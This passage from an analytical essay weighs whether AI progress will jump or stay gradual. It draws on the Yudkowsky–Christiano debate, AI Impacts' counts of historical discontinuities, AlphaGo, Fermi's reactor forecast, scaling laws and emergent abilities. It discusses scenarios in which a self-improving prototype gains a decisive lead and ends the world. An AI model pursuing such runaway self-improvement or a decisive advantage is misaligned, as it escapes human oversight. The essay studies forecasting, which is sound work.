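Which of these is right depends on the returns to research, and uranium provides no evidence about those. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not arguing by analogy, and that nobody should expect to calculate AI's critical point precisely.

### A prototype away from the main investment

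Christiano's argument from competition applies to areas that attract investment. Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale because turning a prototype into a product takes years. In his scenario, the company that built it might have been able to use the same technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would have ended a few years before regulators approved the car.

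Thiel's idea of secrets explains how this could happen in a rich industry. Many companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but according to Yudkowsky, no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computing power was trying to build a similar system. Sometimes the secret is how to combine known ideas. Yudkowsky thought this was true of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. By his account, its parts had precedents across the field, but only DeepMind knew how to put them together, and the result shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold.

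A small difference in results can also lead to a large difference in spending. Yudkowsky pointed out that a slightly better AI might persuade a company's board to invest $100 million in a larger version when a slightly worse one might not. Computing power would then jump even though the design had improved only slightly.

Competitors might not have time to catch up. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky considered a world in which projects use incompatible designs and publish little, so one project's improvements don't help the others. If the leading AI improved fast enough, a seven-day lead could become decisive. At the other extreme, AIs would be similar enough to trade improvements freely, and no project would get far ahead. He leaned towards the first scenario, but acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements.

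Christiano answered that obscure inventions usually have small effects. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and aviation became an industry as aeroplanes improved. Early aeroplanes were not worth much, which is why few people had worked on them. He asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies that had arrived with the kind of impact Yudkowsky expected of AI. His reply is strong for machines that people have to improve and sell. An AI that improves itself could go from crude to powerful inside one laboratory, but the argument from prototypes then depends on the self-improvement feedback loop working.

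Christiano's rule that crowded fields progress smoothly also depends on how broadly we define a field. Average progress across an industry can be smooth even when one part of it jumps, and if that part is important enough, the jump can matter despite the smooth average.

Byrnes expects transformative AI to come from a new paradigm that works on different principles from today's AI and more like a brain. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* revisits a scenario that Yudkowsky had made familiar a decade or two earlier, in which a small team takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. If he is right, forecasts based on language models could remain accurate for those models but be useless for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. He held to this view in a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline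 takeoff*, which the interviewer arranged after being surprised at how capable and well behaved Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had become.

This version depends on the new approach needing little computing power. If it needed huge data centres, its developers would need investors, who would want to see weaker results first, whereas a team that could work on ordinary hardware would not have to convince anyone. But the new approach would also have to arrive before the existing one had transformed the world. And if Christiano is right, it would start out weak. In Cotra's summary of his view, major innovations appear at a low level of ability, and a long period of scaling up and routine improvement follows.

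### An economy that stays on its trend

Yudkowsky's view of regulation was part of a broader claim that modern economies make little use of small amounts of cleverness. Improving the digital currency e-gold by 10% would have been pointless because governments had made it illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which could escape the regulators. Perfect machine translation would not open borders to trade and foreign workers, since language is only one of the barriers. AI might therefore pass through several levels of ability while the economy used very little of each, until AI could start an economy of its own.

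World output also tends to be smooth because it is the sum of a huge number of products, each with several bottlenecks in its production, so a large improvement at one stage barely changes the total. Steady growth in world output is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving steadily, and equally weak evidence that AI isn't improving much.

Christiano expected the economy to respond much earlier. He predicted that producing computing hardware and software, including research on both, would make up something like 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, compared with what he said was a current rate of 3–4%. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of what Christiano had predicted.

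Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about investment. Christiano expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on research, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" under his model. His view could therefore be tested well before the final period. Investment is also a better test than output of whether AI is reaching the economy, because companies can spend heavily on data centres long before regulators let AI build houses.

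### Why there are not more small jumps

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". He thought that if an obscure prototype could suddenly end the world, other prototypes should already have gone from doing nothing to having a large effect. He also thought such a world should see AI products worth $100 billion a year appear without warning.

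Yudkowsky answered that the economy would block many of the smaller jumps, so they would not show up in revenue. He also argued that the decisive AI would be the first to cross a particular threshold, such as having a k above 1 or reaching what he called the "real core of generality". If only one such threshold exists, there is no reason to expect smaller ones before it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet on Codex. Christiano predicted that its revenue would quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested he might win the bet if revenue looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, but they did not agree on how to measure that.

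Yudkowsky's view allows many outcomes, so it gains little support when any one of them happens. Suppose the chance of a year passing without a jump is 95% on the smooth view and 80% on a view that expects frequent jumps. Ten years without a jump then favour the smooth view by (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6 to 1. If the chance for each ordinary year is also 95% on Yudkowsky's view, those ten years don't favour either his view or the smooth one, but an early jump wouldn't be evidence for his view either.

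Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as early jumps that had surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano granted that Go was a real exception, and his best guess was that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had been about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. But he objected that Yudkowsky could not count such cases in his favour while declining to say where the next would occur, which I think is the strongest part of Christiano's challenge.

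 The challenge leaves the version with a single threshold standing, but without a track record to support it.

Yudkowsky also said that both men would predict the near future by extending straight lines wherever they had them. Both would therefore expect several years of accurate trend forecasts, and Yudkowsky would gain little from a bet he could win only at the end of the world.

### Whether anyone could see a jump coming

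Whether AI progress will jump is a separate question from whether it can be forecast. The human example and the critical point are mainly arguments for abrupt change, which can sometimes be predicted. Enrico Fermi worked out in advance when the first nuclear reactor would become self-sustaining, because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can do the same for AI because nobody understands intelligence that well, but this is a further claim and might stop being true. Secrets are a reason to expect both abrupt change and failed forecasts. If outsiders could tell which neglected project was about to succeed, they would invest in it, and it would no longer be neglected. The slow economy is not evidence that AI's abilities will jump or be hard to forecast, but it is a reason not to forecast them from world output.

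Yudkowsky's most direct argument against extrapolation does not assume a sudden jump in AI progress. It draws on the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasts based on the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The curve had held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted.

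Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That trend records what human engineers achieve in a given time. If the engineers were minds running a million times faster, they could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange to expect their next generation of chips to take the usual 18 months. This is a good reason to expect a trend break once AI does the research. Forecasts based on human researchers would then underestimate the pace of progress, but the argument doesn't establish by how much or when the break would come.

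Hanson distrusted arguments of this kind because they rely on quantities nobody can observe, such as the underlying difficulty of making better chips. He preferred to compare AI with earlier changes in the rate of growth, the ones that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that other people chose other comparisons and got different answers, which he took as a sign that AI was too unlike any of them to compare. He conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data.

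Forecasters are similarly divided over the human example. Yudkowsky argued that someone who trusted smooth trends five million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, he argued, that person would have found stone axes unimpressive next to a liver or a wasp's sting. Christiano thought the acceleration was visible by then. Brains had been growing quickly for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands, so an observer could have expected enormous changes within tens of thousands of years. But the observer would have had to choose the acceleration as the trend to extend, and both men were arguing with hindsight.

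The decisive AI might not stand out on the measures forecasters watch. Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look different when a model reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky answered that the new technology might begin without a big jump on existing tasks but improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

Christiano's general defence of extrapolation was that it had a far better record than other forecasting methods. He and Yudkowsky tested this claim on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in a 1988 book that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought the hardware forecast was excellent but the inference from it to AI failed because it left out algorithms. Christiano and Cotra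 interpreted the book as tying human-level AI to the $1,000 computer, and so predicting it for about 2030. Christiano thought this could still make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of that time.

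## How often past technologies jumped, and whether anyone foresaw it

Moravec is only one forecaster, and Christiano and Yudkowsky drew on many other cases. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky's favourites were nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, while Christiano's included chess programs, computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution. Hand-picked examples can support either gradual progress or sudden jumps, so a count of jumps across many technologies would be better evidence, and AI Impacts has tried to make one.

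### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts started with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists the sources of these suggestions, which include a Facebook question, a cash bounty and a Google Images search for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights and deaths from syphilis.

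To express the size of each jump in years, the researchers divided the progress since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. For example, if a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Many apparent jumps were not robust because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to show what the trend had been.

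AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) reports that ten events caused 14 large and robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Grace (2020) describes the events in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor called YBCO. On average, jumps of this kind made up only 1.4% of the data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress.

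Jumps were much more common in a product's features than in how well it did its main job. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked a product's main job had a large jump. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The pattern fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoothest on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, although six trends is a small sample.

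Jumps also tended to come with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not expect the old rate to return.

Whether a technology jumped can depend on the curve the forecaster expected it to follow. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. The same hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but about forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

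AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% is not a base rate for technology in general. The group describes its figures as something like an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count by Nuño Sempere, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%. Both the 32% and the 8% cover jumps at any time in a technology's recorded history, while the dispute about AI concerns one particular period. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump for every thousand years of a trend.

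Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes them hard to compare with AI. Before 1945, explosives took roughly 500 years to double in power per kilogram, so a gain of only 15% counted as a 100-year jump. For a technology that doubles every year, a 100-year jump would multiply performance by about 10³⁰, and a ten-year jump by about a thousand. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without coming near AI Impacts' threshold. The study is good evidence that large jumps happen and are uncommon, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of one in the final period before transformative AI.

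### Flight before and after the Wright Flyer

On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers' Flyer made four flights. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. The National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight* describes the Flyer as the first aeroplane to carry a pilot in controlled, sustained flight under its own power. Several earlier machines had met some of those conditions.

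| Date | Machine | Engine | Pilot | Longest flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1896 | Langley's Aerodrome No. 5 | Yes | No | 3,300 feet, 90 seconds |
| October 1900 | Wright glider | No | Yes | 300–400 feet, up to 15 seconds |
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer | Yes | Yes | 852 feet, 59 seconds |
| 1905 | Improved Wright Flyer | Yes | Yes | About 38 minutes |

Samuel Langley's unpiloted aircraft, described in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, flew almost four times as far as the Wright brothers' Flyer did seven years later. Figures in the National Park Service's *Wright Brothers* imply that the brothers' 1900 glider reached at least 14 miles an hour over the ground, while the Flyer's airspeed was about 34. Yudkowsky's claim that no Wright prototype reached a fifth of the Flyer's speed is wrong if it includes the gliders, which were their main prototypes.

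The Flyer was a jump in whether a person could fly under power at all, but not in distance or speed. The longest flight then became almost 40 times longer in about two years, doubling every four or five months. According to NPS History, no French aircraft had stayed in the air for more than a few seconds by 1906. The Wright brothers' lead supports Yudkowsky's view that a small team can get far ahead in a neglected field. The US Army's refusal even to meet them supports Christiano's view that such inventions start out with little effect.

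Aviation produced its large jump in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner. Grace estimates that if the original Wright Flyer could have crossed the ocean at its own speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But aeroplanes could not make the crossing until they could fly some 1,600 miles, and by then they had been getting faster for 16 years, so a graph of Atlantic crossing speeds shows all that improvement at once. A forecaster who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

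Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile of 1957, which was about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend in the speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross at all. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' data for that trend had crossed at 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, so anyone who followed both could have predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range.

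### More power per kilogram, but not per dollar

Over a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram had risen from about 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. Those 11 additional doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates a jump of about 7,000 years, easily the largest among weapons in the study.

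Cost tells a different story. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, for explosive power equal to one ton of TNT.

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bomb, including the cost of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| Later US plan for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

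These estimates are rough, and the figures for conventional bombs count only the explosive. Still, they show no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper per ton of explosive power in 1945. They became cheaper later, as Christiano's view would predict. But cost per ton doesn't capture much of the atomic bomb's importance, because one aircraft could now cause as much destruction as a large fleet.

The atomic bomb fits less well with Christiano's argument that investors will build a weaker version first. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) points out that a few years before the bomb, even physicists did not generally think it was possible. Nobody had considered investing in nuclear weapons and decided against it. By the time governments took the idea seriously, it was already worth an enormous sum.

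Yudkowsky compares AI with a chain reaction, but AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power per kilogram mainly to the difference between nuclear and chemical energy. Splitting one uranium atom releases about 200 million electron volts, while the explosion of a TNT molecule of similar weight releases about 10 electron volts. After fission was discovered, a physicist could calculate from these figures that a working bomb would be vastly more powerful than any before it, which nobody could have foreseen from the trend in earlier explosives.

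### Go programs against time, money and computing power

Of the three cases, only AlphaGo is an AI system. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called its October 2015 win over the European champion Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". AI Impacts did not include Go among its 38 trends, although it had named Go as a particularly important case to check once someone could adjust for hardware.

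Elo ratings provide an estimate of the size of the jump. A player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) calculates that Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year from the 1970s onwards. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had a rating of 3,739, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, reached about 4,500 after three days of training, with the same thinking time per game. The difference of 761 points is about nine years of progress at the average rate.

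Christiano used a longer comparison to estimate that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend. He estimated that it was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 and assumed that earlier progress was 200 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero represented 16 years of progress in about five, a jump of 11 years. He then adjusted this figure for better hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate ratings. At 84 points a year, the same gain would be 38 years of progress, a jump of 33 years. Both jumps are moderate by AI Impacts' standard, but the lower rate makes the jump three times as large.

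Part of the gain came from hardware. A tournament in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo had 1,202 processors when it played Fan Hui, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with 246 more points on average. At that rate, having 600 times as many processors would add almost 700 points. DeepMind's own tests suggest a smaller effect, since running AlphaGo on a cluster instead of one machine added only about 200 points (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

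Hardware on this scale can't account for a gain of 3,200 points. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a gain that large would take about ten trillion times as much. In the historical data, computing power explains 49% of the variation in strength, so better methods could explain much of the rest.

Spending rose sharply too. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and was the largest AI experiment of its time, whereas individual programmers had written many of the earlier Go programs. The jump would look smaller on a graph of strength against spending, but without knowing the earlier programs' budgets, nobody can tell how much smaller.

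Chess programs, which had attracted far more effort than Go programs, improved much more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008, when the organisation that rated the programs started using faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared. The contrast with Go supports Christiano's claim that jumps happen in neglected fields, but it does not show whether the research that leads to transformative AI will be more like chess or Go.

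### How Fermi's group predicted the critical layer

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, was a stack of graphite blocks on a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. Many of the blocks held lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. Some neutrons in a pile escape through its surface, and the materials absorb others before they can split an atom. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so each new layer, about four inches thick, brought Chicago Pile-1 closer to the critical point, where the reaction would sustain itself.

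Nobody knew beforehand exactly how large the pile had to be. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), Fermi explains that the group planned a rough sphere with the best materials near the centre. They built it inside a tent of balloon fabric so they could pump out the air if the pile turned out slightly too small.

Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, and the pile multiplied them long before it could sustain a reaction. To measure this multiplication, the group left indium foil near the centre every night. The neutrons made the foil radioactive, and in the morning the group counted its activity, A. A would rise towards infinity as the pile approached the critical point, and such a curve makes it hard to tell at what size the pile will become critical.

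Theory gave the group a better quantity to plot, R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. If the materials were only just good enough for an infinitely large pile to sustain a reaction, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant as layers were added. With better materials, R²/A would fall as the pile grew and reach zero at the critical layer, so the group could estimate that layer by extending the falling curve to zero.

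The first three columns below come from Fermi's measurements. The last shows what a forecaster would have predicted for A by assuming it kept growing at the same percentage rate as between layers 15 and 25.

| Layer | Activity A | R²/A | Exponential forecast of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | 42 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 148 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 590 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 1,840 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 3,910 |
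| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 5,710 |
| 57 | No limit | – | 8,330 |

The exponential is never off by more than about 35% up to layer 51, six layers before the end, but it has no critical point. R²/A, calculated from the same foils, clearly falls toward zero. A straight line through its values at layers 15 and 25 reaches zero between layers 47 and 48, one through layers 36 and 45 at layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 at layer 56. The early estimates are too low because the real curve bends slightly, but they erred on the safe side. Fermi read the full curve as reaching zero at about the 56th layer.

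The group built 57 layers. Well before the critical layer, they had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they removed the cadmium once a day to check their progress. On the afternoon of 1 December 1942, they laid the last layer, and the physicists Herbert Anderson and Walter Zinn measured the activity. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, the two were certain that the pile would sustain a reaction once they removed the cadmium. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the cadmium in place and left the pile until the next day.

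Fermi was confident enough on 2 December to stop for lunch before the final step. The reaction became self-sustaining that afternoon, officially at 3:36. With all the cadmium removed, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. At about half a watt, the automatic safety rods dropped in and stopped the reaction.

The group knew from theory which quantity would reach zero, but they needed these nightly foil measurements to predict where. Without them, the forecast would have been much worse. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Tests on smaller stacks had slightly underestimated how well the materials multiplied neutrons.

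### What a forecaster of AI would have to plot

A forecaster of AI would first need a measure that reaches a known value when the change occurs, and none of the usual measures does. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as companies use more computing power, but no theory specifies the loss at which a model could take over AI research. No theory specifies the time horizon or ECI score at which that would happen either. The closest counterpart to R²/A is 1 − k, where k is the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure k for AI.

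The theory used to choose the measure would also have to be right. Physicists once thought their theory of superconductors ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new type of material that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a material called YBCO did so at over 90 kelvin. Fermi's group tested their materials in smaller stacks before relying on the theory for the full pile. An AI forecaster could similarly check whether a proposed measure correctly predicts smaller changes, such as when AI takes over one part of the research process.

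Then the forecaster would need readings from the system itself as it approaches the change. Fermi could get one every night by putting a foil in the middle of the pile. AI research happens mostly inside a few companies, which decide what to measure and what to publish. Those companies also change their chips, data, methods and staff at the same time, whereas Fermi's group added layers of much the same kind and could see each layer's effect.

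Even with all this, a forecaster might not be able to give a date. Fermi's curve predicted the layer at which the pile would go critical, and his group knew when they would reach that layer because they controlled how fast they built. A forecaster who knew how capable AI had to be to sustain its own improvement would still have to predict how quickly companies would get there, which depends on their spending, their supply of chips and how much AI is already speeding up their work.

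## Whether steady gains in training produce sudden abilities

Pretraining loss is the one common measure of AI progress that developers can forecast from a formula. They train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, that predicts the loss of a larger model. But a model's usefulness and danger depend on its abilities, so a forecaster also needs to know which abilities come with a given loss. A smooth fall in loss could bring an ability gradually or all at once.

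### How a scaling law forecasts loss

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which in simpler notation is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

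The computing power needed for training is proportional to N × D. If α and β are both one third, a model with 8 times as many parameters and 8 times as much data has half the avoidable loss, since the cube root of 8 is 2, and needs 64 times as much computing power. If E is 0.5 and the loss today is 0.9, using 64 times the computing power lowers the loss to 0.7, and another factor of 64 lowers it to 0.6. The gains shrink, but the developer can calculate them before paying for the larger model.

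Even forecasts of loss have gone wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so developers had been training models on too little data. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the unreliability of small experiments on poor tuning. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could not detect a scaling law. With 256, they got an accurate one from models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on models about eight times as large. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further.

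A scaling law also assumes that the training method stays the same. A better network design or better data changes the constants, and the formula doesn't predict when such improvements will come. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a December 2026 post that better algorithms had become so important that loss was a much better guide to a model's ability than training compute. The source for this is a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

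### Success on a task of 100 steps

Small gains in reliability can produce a large gain on a long task. Suppose every step of a task must succeed, and each step has the same, independent chance of success. The chance of finishing the task is then the chance per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length finished half the time |
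|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Someone who tests only the 100-step task sees models go from failing it to sometimes completing it to usually completing it, while reliability per step rises by less than 5 percentage points. The last column, a simple version of METR's time horizon, grows about tenfold when the error rate falls tenfold. If the error rate halved every year, the horizon would double every year without any jump.

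The rise is less abrupt than the table suggests. To go from 10% to 90% success on the 100-step task, the error rate per step has to fall from about 2.3% to 0.1%, which takes almost four and a half halvings. A 1,000-step task needs nearly the same number, so longer tasks become possible later, but the transition takes just as long once it starts. With longer tasks, forecasters mostly lose the early warning, because a score of 0.6% on a 200-problem test means about one success, which could easily be luck.

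A jump can still happen if a model learns something that helps at every step. If a model that gets 95% of steps right learns to find and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will get 99.5% right, and its success rate on the 100-step task will rise from 0.6% to 61%. A forecaster who had measured reliability per step could explain the jump afterwards but would have had no reason to expect it.

Real errors are not independent either. If a model does 99 of the 100 steps perfectly and always fails at the other one, its average reliability per step is 99%, but its success rate on the task is zero, rather than the 37% that independent errors would give. Fixing that one step would suddenly make the model able to do the whole task. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's two-hour tasks suggest that failures cluster in this way.

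### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere described abilities as "emergent" if small models lacked them and larger models had them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) summarises this work as finding that, on some benchmarks, only models trained with a great deal of computing power score above chance. A forecast based on the small models' scores would have predicted that larger models would also score at about chance.

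Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. If the test gave credit for each digit, the same three models would score 50%, 80% and 95%, and the improvement would look gradual.

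The reply gives good reason to doubt that something abrupt happened inside the model. It is less reassuring to people who have to prepare for the ability, because an accountant can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct. The finer score is mainly useful for forecasting, because it improves before the strict score does.

The choice of score doesn't explain every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks. The pattern remained when the researchers switched to continuous scores that give partial credit. On other tasks, performance improved from the start. Lourie and colleagues likewise conclude from later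 work that well-chosen scores remove some but not all of the irregularity. Lourie had earlier found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, and on others it falls at first and then recovers.

A threshold in loss can be found only after someone trains a model that crosses it, but it is then useful for predicting when other models will gain the same ability. According to Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their size and design differ. The rule can fail when the data differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. AI companies often change their training data, so a threshold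 measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

### Forecasting an ability while models still score near zero

Forecasts work best when the smaller models already have some of the ability. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models on a set of standard tests, with an average error of 4 percentage points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network instead of a formula, and trained it on the training histories of publicly available models. Given a new model's scores so far and its loss on individual pieces of text, the network forecast the model's later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual S-shaped scaling laws. Its designers argue that no single formula fits all the ways scores develop.

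*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared two ways to forecast the benchmark scores of models that act over many steps. One predicts the score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The other first predicts a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating, and then predicts the score from that. Both need enough successes on the benchmark to fit a curve.

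*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test of the harder case. The researchers made hard problems easier by giving models hints. Some hints were the first part of a worked solution, and others were the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each word of the answer. The researchers then fitted a single S-shaped curve to accuracy as a function of hint size and model scale. For example, if seeing another tenth of the solution helps as much as tripling the computing power, small models with large hints can show the part of the curve that larger models will reach without hints. Setting the hint size to zero in the fitted curve gives a forecast of the larger models' accuracy.

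Van Adrichem and colleagues studied a series of models that scored almost nothing on a set of school mathematics problems until their training compute reached about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, even models trained with a thousandth as much compute got more than 7% right. Using hints and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast how a model trained with a thousand times more compute would score without hints. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and the forecast was still 12 points too low after they added models of up to 10²² operations. Across several families of models and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, using hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

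This is strong evidence that a score of zero can conceal measurable progress. However, the large models already existed, so the researchers were testing the method on known results. Their main comparison also left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so it is a poor guide to how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Hints reveal part of a known solution, so researchers cannot give them for research problems that no one has solved, although they could use problems solved after the model's training data ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hinting to extend to long tasks by AI agents, but they tested it on questions with known answers.

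Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead looked inside small language models for signs that they were about to learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Before a small model can do this, it forms a component that keeps track of the previous word or word fragment. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point. They learned induction in almost exactly the same order as they formed the component, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component typically formed 975 training steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the model learned induction.

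Howe also built an artificial language in which the component was useful for a different reason. There it formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. This work comes closest to what Fermi had with his foils, a measurement from inside the system and a theory of what it leads to. But researchers understand induction in small models unusually well, and they have no comparable account of how a model becomes good at AI research.

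### Pachocki's thresholds

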